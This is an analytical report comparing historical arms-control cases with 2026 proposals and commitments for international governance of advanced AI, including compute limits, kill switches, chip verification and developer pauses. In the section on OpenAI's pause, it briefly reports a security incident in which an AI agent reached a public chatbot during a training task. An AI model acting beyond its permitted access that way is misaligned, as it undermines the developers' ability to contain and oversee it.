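The trial looks more like a pretext for Germany's departure than a cause of it. It probably affected the timing and made Hitler's case more persuasive abroad, but a two-year trial would hardly have satisfied a government that wanted to expand its forces immediately. Hitler later offered to accept international supervision of an army of 300,000 and an air force half the size of France's. That offer shows he was willing to discuss inspection while Germany rearmed, not that he would have accepted it as a step towards disarmament.

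The months lost before Hitler took power may have mattered more. In April 1932 Brüning had asked for an army or militia of 200,000, with shorter service, and offered to keep Germany's limits on offensive weapons if other countries adopted them. MacDonald and the American secretary of state thought this could be the basis of a settlement, but Tardieu stayed in Paris, citing laryngitis. Davies considers the terms unfair to France, which would have lost its heavy weapons without gaining any protection. Still, France could have bargained with Brüning over the terms. The European army later suffered from a similar delay.

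### A nuclear fleet with many crews

West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and it relied on the United States to defend it with American ones. The Wilson Center explains that the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 and the long-range missiles that followed made this protection less certain, because an American president who defended Europe would now be risking American cities. American officials worried that West Germany might eventually want its own bomb.

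The proposed multilateral force, in its best-known version, would have had 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles. Several NATO countries would have owned the ships together, and each crew would have included sailors from several of them, so that no country could easily leave with its share. In December 1962 President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed at Nassau to work towards such a force. France turned down a similar offer, according to a chronology by the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium (2018).

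Most of the other allies did not feel a strong need for the multilateral nuclear force. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research surveyed the views of five allies without nuclear weapons and judged Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Greece relatively satisfied. Only West Germany was restless about having no share in the weapons.

Under the American proposal, members would have owned the missiles jointly, but nobody could have fired them without the consent of the United States. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, accepted this in April 1963, according to Kustnetsov in *The Multilateral Force debates*. The Germans worried more that other European countries would also have a veto. If five governments had to agree to fire and each independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only 59% of the time. Requiring unanimity protects members from misuse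 of a joint weapon but makes the weapon less reliable as a defence. The same would be true of a powerful AI system under joint control.

In June 1964, the British defence secretary, Peter Thorneycroft, told Parliament that the voting rules were still undecided but that he assumed an American veto would apply (Hansard, 1964). *Germany and MLF*, a comment piece in the Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, reported that the West German defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, spoke openly of persuading the Americans to give up their special veto once the fleet existed. It put the planned German share of the cost at 40%.

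The fleet might have become a staged transfer whose last step the members had never agreed on. West Germany could pay for the ships in the hope of gaining more control later, while the United States could build them expecting to keep its veto. Leaving this unsettled made the first step easier to accept, but the allies would have had to argue about the last and most important step after the missiles were at sea.

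### Why the fleet gave way to a treaty

The project never had enough supporters. France stayed out, Britain would not commit itself, and members of the US Congress had doubts. The Labour government that took office in London in October 1964 put forward a rival plan, *Atlantic Nuclear Force Her Majesty's Government Proposal* (1964), built around existing British and American forces. In December President Johnson told his officials to stop pressing the allies to agree. He did not formally cancel the fleet, and Lahti, in a dissertation on the period, calls its end a "silent abandonment".

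The Soviet Union also objected that the fleet would bring West Germany closer to having nuclear weapons. Once the United States wanted a treaty with the Soviet Union to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, the fleet became an obstacle. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because the project was already in trouble among the allies.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, forbids nuclear states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control of them, to anyone, and forbids its other members to make or receive them. West Germany signed in 1969 and ratified the treaty in 1975. This commitment was much broader than West Germany's 1954 promise, which had covered only weapons made on its own soil.

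West Germany got less control than the fleet might have offered. From the end of 1966 it had a seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where allies discussed how they might use nuclear weapons. American troops and American-controlled warheads also stayed on its territory. Consultation and protection seem to have been enough to keep West Germany from building a bomb, although it might not have built one anyway.

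Germany refused temporary military inequality in 1933, but West Germany accepted lasting inequality in the 1960s. West Germany was a democracy with no plans for conquest, and it had a powerful ally to defend it. Either difference could explain why it accepted. A country without advanced AI might similarly accept a promise of protection and a voice in decisions instead of a share in the systems, if it trusted the country that had them.

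### The cases side by side

The table includes the settlement of 1954, which limited West German arms without transferring an army to a joint body.

| Case | Rivals or allies | Speed | Terms | Outside guarantor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament conference, 1932–34 | Rivals | Staged over about eight years | Unequal until the last years | None | Germany left and rearmed |
| Atomic energy, 1946–49 | Rivals | Staged, with the order in dispute | Formally equal, unequal in effect | None | No transfer, and a Soviet bomb in 1949 |
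| Coal and steel pool, from 1950 | Former enemies becoming allies | Staged, with a five-year transition | Equal | United States | Lasted half a century |
| European army, 1950–54 | Allies | Nearly immediate under the 1952 treaty | Nearly equal under the treaty | United States | The French parliament stopped it |
| Settlement of 1954 | Allies | Limits applied from the start | Unequal | United States, with British help | West Germany joined NATO and armed within limits |
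| Multilateral force, early 1960s | Allies | Never settled | Unequal, with an American veto | United States | Dropped in favour of a treaty and consultation |

Both successes had an outside guarantor, but so did two of the failures. Speed does not distinguish the successes from the failures either, because one success was staged and the other took effect at once. The clearest pattern seems to be that both plans between rivals failed, but chance could explain it. If two of the six cases were picked at random as the successes, both would be among the four between allies 40% of the time.

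The rivals also had no guarantor, so the table cannot show whether rivalry or the lack of a guarantor caused the failures. If each of the four conditions has only two possible values, there are 16 combinations, and these cases cover at most five. None of them is an immediate transfer between rivals, the combination that matters most for the United States and China. Gromyko's 1946 proposal to destroy all atomic bombs within three months comes closest, but the Americans never tried it.

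The cases are not independent, either. Negotiators in 1954 reused parts of the failed army treaty, and Germany's place in Europe was at issue in five of the six cases. The cases were also chosen with AI in mind, and a different selection could change the pattern. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, Britain, the United States and Japan accepted unequal limits on their battleships without an outside guarantor, and the treaty stayed in force until the end of 1936. It transferred nothing to a joint body, but neither did the settlement of 1954. Adding the 1922 treaty to the table would give rivals one success in three attempts, compared with two in four for allies.

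## Proposals for AI and the order in which they would transfer control

No historical case shows an immediate transfer between rivals, but some proposals for AI come close to one on paper. For any plan that relies on inspection, Emery-Xu and colleagues ask how soon others would discover cheating, how soon the cheater could break out, and whether anyone could stop it in time. They also ask where the major powers would stand if the plan collapsed, and how states would get from the present to the finished arrangement. The answers to these last two questions depend on the timetable, and few of the proposals below give them in detail.

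### One facility and a ban everywhere else

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) made the oldest and most abrupt of these proposals in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the work people do.) A single, heavily guarded facility would be the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully develop advanced AI. Member states would immediately ban all other training runs above a suggested limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That limit reflects the models of 2023. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more.

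Members would immediately transfer the right to train models above a limit on computing power, but would keep their chips. Governments would order cloud providers, which rent out computing power, to refuse training runs above the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this would need no new domestic monitoring, because providers already track the size of the jobs they run. Controls on the chip supply would come later, to make the ban last. Until then, a member could leave and resume training almost immediately. The proposal would bar scientists who leave the facility from doing similar work elsewhere, but it has no rule for states that leave.

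Work inside the facility would go in stages. Researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. They would move on to stronger systems only if they succeeded. Otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. While they waited, any model that a member had hidden would keep its value.

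Hausenloy and colleagues imagine that the United States and a few other countries would first halt advanced AI development by national law, and that these bans would lead to a treaty and the facility. The leader would therefore stop before its rivals had promised anything. If a treaty took 27 months, as the coal and steel pool did, and a Chinese company caught up with a paused United States after six months, China could be ahead for most of the negotiations. Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside, so they do not explain why the United States would accept this.

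### Ownership instead of close inspection

Emery-Xu and colleagues give a clearer reason for moving capability into one body. If states keep their chips under an agreed limit, inspectors must determine whether each large cluster is running permitted or forbidden training. If one body controls the chips, inspectors need only check that nobody else has enough of them to build a rival system. The Americans who planned international ownership of atomic plants in 1946 made a similar argument. Each state would lose some sovereignty, because it would entrust part of its security to an organisation it did not control.

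This advantage arrives only when the transfer is complete. Halfway through, members would still have large clusters, so inspectors would have to watch what those clusters were computing and track other chips being moved to the joint body. A staged transfer would probably need its most intrusive inspections in the middle, which is a reason to keep the transition short. Some intrusive checks might remain afterwards. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that if fairly modest AI systems could help people make biological weapons, states would need to check for those systems worldwide.

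They also see a danger in starting with limits and moving to a monopoly later. Limits hold back the leaders while others catch up, which could leave more competitors near the front, each tempted to cheat. Without limits, the advantages of scale might let one project pull so far ahead that the others gave up, and a monopoly could emerge by itself. But the others might resist instead. In the bargaining models, a state that sees its position getting worse has a reason to act while it still can.

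### An American-led project with a short monopoly

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out a more detailed plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought. He describes the plan as work in progress and expects its specifics to be largely wrong. The project would build AGI, defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people, and eventually superintelligence. It would be modelled on Intelsat, an organisation that states founded in 1964 to run communications satellites.

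A few democracies would first form a coalition to bargain together with the United States. After reaching a deal, they would invite other countries to join. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the others are important to the supply of chips. Taiwan would not be a founder, because leaving it out might make it easier for China to join later.

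Members would contribute money, goods or services. They would promise not to train any model above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a thousand times the limit in MAGIC, unless the project approved it and checked that it could not automate much AI research. They would keep their chips and could buy more. The project would hire existing companies to develop its models and would own the results, but the draft treaty has no rule about the models those companies already own.

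Forethought wants this joint project to have at least a short monopoly on developing AGI, so that it can slow down when AI systems start to improve their successors rapidly. A pause of even a few months could be valuable at that point. To get far enough ahead, the project would carry out training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, a drawback that Forethought accepts in return for more control at the end. A rival outside the project would immediately see it speed up, but would have to trust that it would slow down later.

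The United States would get 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that followed the rules would share 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or amending the treaty, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

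The founders' agreement is the more important of these two conditions. Only countries can vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, just over two thirds. It could then make major decisions alone unless it also needed the other founders' agreement. The draft treaty attached to the plan requires two thirds of the votes but omits the founders' agreement, perhaps by oversight.

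The treaty would be temporary, and members would settle permanent terms within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Waiting avoids fixing the rules before anyone knows what AGI is like, but the most important negotiation would come after what could be the largest shift in power. If the United States had taken control of the systems by then, its partners would have little left to bargain with.

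Forethought's draft has two safeguards against this. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for them. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. The draft has no clause on leaving, so these safeguards would also have to cover a founder that left.

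### Restrictions after a long preparation

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that states restrict AI development instead of pooling it. An appendix to their draft agreement sets out six stages.

| Stage | Main steps | What the United States and China give up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin research on verification | Very little |
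| 2 | They exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and data centres, and give notice of large training runs | Some secrecy |
| 3 | They negotiate the restrictions and test ways to check how chips are used | More secrecy |
| 4 | The agreement takes effect | Large training runs, some research and unmonitored clusters of chips |
| 5 | The world works out how to build superintelligence safely | Nothing further |
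| 6 | The world puts those solutions into practice | Not specified |

The stages have no dates or set triggers. Scher and colleagues expect governments to take larger steps as political will grows, and point out that past arms control also began with transparency and confidence-building. Almost every major concession comes in stage 4, so the right to train would be transferred almost all at once after gradual preparation.

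A long preparation could make stage 4 less effective. Scher and colleagues warn that delay allows more chips to spread and gives governments time to build secret facilities. Small stockpiles of chips would also become more useful as algorithms improved. They cite a threefold yearly reduction in the computing power needed for the same work. At that rate, the 16 H100-equivalents that anyone may keep unmonitored could, after three years, do work that would have needed 432 at the start. The council could lower the limit, but smaller clusters are harder to find. Restrictions on research might slow this progress, but they also begin only in stage 4.

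### Finding the chips

Once the agreement takes effect, each member has 120 days to find all its larger clusters and bring them into declared sites that inspectors can monitor. Owners keep their chips and can go on using existing models. Most large data centres could stay where they are. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

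Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that anything below 100 could be quite difficult to find. Large sites are visible to satellites and use a lot of electricity. At 700 watts each, 10,000 H100 chips draw 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. For smaller sites, governments would require owners to report their chips, then compare the reports with manufacturers' sales records. They could also interview technicians, reward whistleblowers, buy up chips and pose as buyers on the black market.

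Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. On the draft's assumptions, 16 of these chips would need two years to reach the banned level of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could reach it in 12 days if they worked together equally well. A search that found 99% of the smuggled chips would still miss between 1,000 and 10,000.

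Scher and colleagues also consider handling the largest sites first, though their draft keeps a single deadline. Under the staged version, members would declare data centres with more than 100,000 chips in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and would deal with smaller ones later. This would give intelligence agencies time to improve their search, but it might also give states more opportunities to hide chips. None of the other proposals compares single and staged deadlines as directly. One compromise would be to require members to register every cluster early but move them in stages. Chips that were never registered would remain a problem either way.

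### Leaving the agreement

A member can leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. During that year, it must either permanently disable its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or send them abroad, under control that the agreement's executive council approves. After it leaves, other states may still use cyberattacks or military force to stop it from developing superintelligence.

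A member that leaves lawfully therefore loses chips it could have kept by staying. This should discourage casual departures, but a government that had decided to race would do better to break the agreement without notice. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. They suggest the United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or make chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences.

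The draft also lets members break out of the agreement fairly quickly, because their chips stay on their own territory. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can keep using today's AI. If states instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The danger is greatest if one breach could decide the outcome. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that reciprocity depends on the threat of future retaliation, and that a state with a sufficiently powerful AI system might make retaliation impossible.

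### Middle powers that pool first

Other countries could begin without waiting for the United States or China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies pool computing power, researchers and data to build advanced models together. (Its first author, Adrien Abecassis, is not the David Abecassis who worked on the agreement with Scher.) Members could contribute in different proportions, and national computing centres could take part in shared training while keeping control of their own machines and data. The blueprint has no timetable for members to hand over more and no rule for leaving.

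The partnership would add a competitor if it succeeded, because its stated aim is to reach the frontier and perhaps surpass it. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had about 79,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. The European Union plans five centres with at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027, although American capacity will also grow. In the race models, a distant follower has little reason to take large risks, and the danger rises as the follower becomes nearly competitive. The partnership might therefore intensify the race only a little at first, and a good deal more once it had almost caught up.

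Abecassis and colleagues expect a better result. They want the partnership to concentrate on reliable AI, and think its responsible approach could attract scarce researchers and push other developers into a race to the top. This could happen, but they offer no evidence that it would, and companies might keep their researchers by paying them more instead of taking more care. The blueprint's figures on talent are also less encouraging than they look, because the 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers it counts as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China include people who left their home countries long ago.

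Such a coalition could be the first step in Forethought's plan, because it would strengthen the allies' position in talks with the United States. Forethought lists several threats the allies could make, including building a rival programme that cuts corners on safety and selling model weights to China. They might have to start racing to make such a threat credible. Forethought also mentions a safer option, which is to buy as many chips as possible and promise to use them only in an international project. That would give the allies some leverage without another developer training its own models.

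### Objections to a single body

An organisation with a monopoly on the most capable AI might use it to dominate everyone else. Emery-Xu and colleagues report a hope that such a body would lack the physical means to do so, just as a scientific agency could not deliver an atomic bomb. This is less reassuring for AI, because cyberattacks don't require a physical delivery system. Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, since its members fear one another and will insist on checks. Few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader is also safer than one picked at random. But the median leader has influence only if power is spread fairly evenly, and the United States, with 52% of the votes, could decide every ordinary question.

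The strongest member might also capture the body. Dividing the encrypted weights among the founders would make this harder, but Forethought proposes it only if technically feasible. A data centre normally has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, and the host government could try to seize them then. Scher and Thiergart's doubts about whether existing chips could withstand an attack by a determined state also apply here.

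Kill switches could protect the weaker members, but they might also make the project unreliable. If each of nine governments could shut it down alone, and each had a 5% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one shutdown that year would be 37%. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that training runs could instead require digital keys from several major powers. They also suggest putting data centres where any major power could destroy them. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China must agree before the executive council can act, which would prevent either from capturing it but allow either to block it. Other countries would at first have no vote. Members should test any safeguards before the body receives anything worth capturing, which is a case for a preparatory stage even if the transfer that follows is immediate.

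Keeping all the weights in one place might attract thieves. Hausenloy and colleagues propose cutting the facility off from the internet and dividing its staff into separate groups. They cite the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, as a large project that stayed secret. It was kept from the public, but Soviet spies at Los Alamos passed on details of the bomb. Having fewer sites could still reduce the risk of theft. If ten companies each had a 3% chance of losing their weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 26%, so a single site could be several times as vulnerable as each company and a theft would still be less likely overall. A theft from that site might do more damage, though. During a staged transfer, the companies and the joint body might all hold copies, which would give thieves more targets than before the transfer.

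The leading state has the least reason to join. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that anyone could compensate a country for giving up a large lead. Forethought's proposal would offer the United States shared costs, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. If that were not enough, allies could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or close their markets. Forethought adds that these threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would keep control of most decisions. But if the United States kept more control, the project would protect its partners less and give China less reason to stop racing.

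Scher and colleagues expect political will to appear once leaders understand the danger, although they concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025. Greater concern might not be enough, because two governments could both believe that superintelligence would be a catastrophe and still refuse to stop if each thought the other would cheat. Scher and colleagues' work on verification addresses this problem better than their expectation of political will does.

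### The timetables compared

| Design | What passes first | What members keep meanwhile | What triggers the next step | If a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The right to train above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Chips and specialised AI | Nothing specified for members; the facility moves on when its models are proven safe | No rule |
| International monopoly | Control of essential inputs, probably chips | Possibly code and data analysis | Nothing specified | No rule, though rivals might be able to destroy the data centres |
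| Forethought's project | Money and the right to train above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP without approval | Chips and smaller models | Permanent terms follow within five years of AGI, or by 2045 | No rule, but kill switches and divided weights limit what it can take |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Information, then the right to train | Ownership of chips and use of existing models | Political will, then a 120-day deadline for chips | 12 months' notice, and its large clusters go abroad or stop working |
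| Middle-power blueprint | Shares of computing power, staff, data and money | National computing centres and sensitive data | Nothing specified | No rule |

The authors generally give better reasons for what should come first than for when the next step should follow. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that a ban must accompany the facility because testing a dangerous system after training may be too late. They only suggest that national bans could lead to a treaty. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain why control of chips would reduce the need for inspection, but do not say how quickly states should hand over that control.

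Scher and colleagues give the most complete reasons for their order. Inspectors cannot check how chips are used until they know where the chips are, so finding chips comes before monitoring them. Scher and colleagues also explain why the limits on research and on training must start together. The case for starting with transparency rests mainly on the history of arms control, and the atomic talks of 1946 show that even early disclosures can be hard to accept. The draft does not explain what would move governments from one stage to the next.

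Abecassis and colleagues have a sound economic reason for pooling computing power first, because training a model costs the same no matter how many countries use it. Forethought argues that a small founding group would reach agreement faster, and that selling shares in stages would help pay for successive training runs.

The deadlines have less support. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate large data centres within days or weeks, but admit moving chips could take longer if members had to build new space for them, so 120 days may be too short. Forethought gives no reason for choosing five years after AGI.

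## What developers and governments did in 2026 when one of them held back

No state or company handed control of an AI capability to an international body in 2026. Some shared information, let outsiders examine their work or promised restraint. Osgood hoped that small concessions like these would draw larger ones from a rival, so it matters who moved first and whether anyone reciprocated.

| Step in 2026 | Who moved first | Who answered | Does it bind? |
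|---|---|---|---|
| September: outside evaluators inside the company | Anthropic | OpenAI, within hours | No |
| September: pause in training | OpenAI | Apparently nobody | No |
| September: channel for AI incidents | The United States and China together | Not applicable | A public promise without published rules |
| September: White House accord | Six companies together | Not applicable | No |
| By October: delay in training | Anthropic | Apparently nobody | No |
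| November: human control of military AI | The United States and China together | Not applicable | No, and no written statement mentions it |
| November: shared capability thresholds | OpenAI | Too early to tell | No |

### Evaluators inside the companies

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A competitor could therefore keep Anthropic from pausing by staying close behind it.

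On 12 September Amodei offered to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic's offices, systems and internal risk assessments, much as if they worked there, whatever its rivals did. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, the evaluators could publish their findings, within some limits for confidentiality and security. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei's call for oversight within hours, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan. The news agency ANI reported that Altman also promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

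This is the year's clearest case of reciprocity. The promise also has a drawback for a company, because evaluators may publish things it would rather keep quiet. METR has already reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. The finding supported Amodei's warning that progress was speeding up, but also showed that his own company had not slowed down.

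Neither company gives up any capability by letting evaluators in. In late November, Amodei was still asking Congress to require evaluators, so he evidently did not expect promises to cover the whole industry.

In September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the talks to an essay that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published in July, so they began too early to be a response to Amodei. The three companies hope to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

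### Two pauses

OpenAI says its September pause in training set it back against competitors. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links the pause to several security incidents, including one in which an AI agent reached a public chatbot during a training task.

Soon afterwards, Anthropic postponed pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model from November to January. Amodei said the delay of at least six weeks would let the company better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what people intend). Because he gave separate reasons for the delay, the timing is weak evidence that OpenAI's pause led to Anthropic's.

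Outsiders cannot check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start. It still accepts that the schedule changed, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial. He says the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. If he is right, Anthropic could lose between about an eighth and a quarter of its lead over China. The actual loss is probably smaller, since the company can use its chips for other work during the delay.

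Anthropic had already made a sacrifice that may have been larger. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. But a company that delays only a release can still use the model in its own research, so its rivals may have little reason to slow down.

Anthropic also began keeping each new frontier model out of research on future models for 14 days. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company that trains a new model every 120 days could use its newest model for this research on 106 of those days under Anthropic's rule, but on only 30 under a 90-day rule. Anthropic's own wait is therefore much shorter than the one it wants for all developers, as bargaining theory would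 predict. The voluntary rule also exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

### The White House accord

On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. They signed together, so none had to go first. The accord became more specific on 3 December, when the signatories met administration officials. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company promised to have an internal team and an outside auditor checking the safety of its models by the end of the year. Each would also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January.

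These dates will make it easier to see whether the companies do what they promised, but the auditors' findings may stay private. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin note in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that the accord does not require companies to tell regulators about safety problems and sets no deadlines for reporting them. A company could also meet every date while training new models as fast as before.

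### Washington and Beijing

In late September President Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due in November. The channel could be useful even if the race doesn't slow down. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would convince the other that AI agents had broken into the other's infrastructure by accident. But the governments have not said what counts as an incident.

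A more basic difficulty, according to Lee and Hedlin, is that neither government may have much to report. No federal law requires American developers to tell the government about safety incidents. In China, several agencies share authority over AI companies, and many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to models. Lee and Hedlin also report that Beijing has sent officials to Chinese laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models. Such limits would be a real restraint, but nothing in their account suggests that Beijing was responding to anything the United States had done.

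The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump announced the next day that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). News reports on the summit do not describe a separate session of the dialogue. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave the most specific result when he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made by AI.

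VOA notes that this understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The official Chinese account, from the state news agency Xinhua, is vaguer. The passage quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions.

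An army that kept this promise might have to act more slowly. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. Neither side can easily tell whether an officer on the other side made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation, so a government could break the promise with little risk of being caught.

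The United States was meanwhile trying to widen its lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. The two governments had discussed how they might use AI, but they were still competing to build the best systems.

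### OpenAI's proposed thresholds

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. A few hours later OpenAI proposed that all leading developers accept shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Before a model passed each threshold, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. According to Anews, the proposal builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November, so the company was already working on the idea before Amodei's second essay appeared.

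OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower is better, and a model that typically gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. InfoCom reports that Pachocki admitted the figures are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect gains from reasoning step by step. A developer could therefore keep its perplexity at the agreed level and still make its system more capable by letting it reason for longer. OpenAI has published its own figures, but outsiders cannot check them because they come from its internal code.

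OpenAI did not name a value for the first threshold or say who would enforce it. If developers did agree on a value, the thresholds could change their relative power, which none of the year's other joint steps did. The leading company would reach the limit first and have to wait until its safeguards were good enough, while its rivals caught up, so it might be the hardest company to persuade.

### The race in the same months

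Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to a Freedom Bunker article hostile to Amodei's plan. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first pacing essay, and two more models on 9 November. These releases show that the companies kept competing for customers, but they are weaker evidence about whether anyone slowed down, because the companies had probably done much of the training before September. A slowdown that began that autumn would mostly affect the models of 2027.

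ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had implied that slowing the whole industry was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. By 22 November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, was warning that people would struggle to control systems vastly more capable than themselves, but his warning did not commit the company to anything.

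Trump's position shifted a little. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that in September he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that it must stay under human control. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he also said "whoever wins SI wins" (SI is his administration's abbreviation for superintelligence).

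Companies that want binding rules have made little progress in Washington. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's legislative plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies could afford to comply and start-ups could not. Ya Libnan notes that eleven weeks after the first essay there were no new laws or real enforcement.

### Reciprocity or cheap promises

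An optimist could see these steps as the start of something larger. OpenAI answered Anthropic's offer on evaluators almost at once, the White House accord was given dates within ten weeks, and Trump went from rejecting international rules to announcing joint guardrails with China. Audits and common measurements would also be useful to a joint body later, because its members could not verify a transfer without them.

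The less hopeful reading is that developers and governments agreed to these steps because they had to give up so little. OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's training delay were probably the biggest sacrifices, and no rival appears to have matched either. Each side kept its chips, weights and research in the steps that rivals matched or took together.

An easy step is also weak evidence of the intentions of whoever takes it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a company sincerely wants to slow down, and is certain that a sincere company would take a particular step. If a company that meant to keep racing would take the same step 90% of the time, seeing it should raise the government's estimate only to 53%. If a racing company would take it only 20% of the time, the estimate should rise to 83%. Hiring an auditor is probably closer to the first case, and stopping a training run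 is probably closer to the second.

Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his second essay, but this may not show that investors expected its delay to do little financial harm. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, and investors could already have read about a delay in the prospectus. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic's own drive towards superintelligence pushes others to race. If so, a six-week delay may do little to reassure them.

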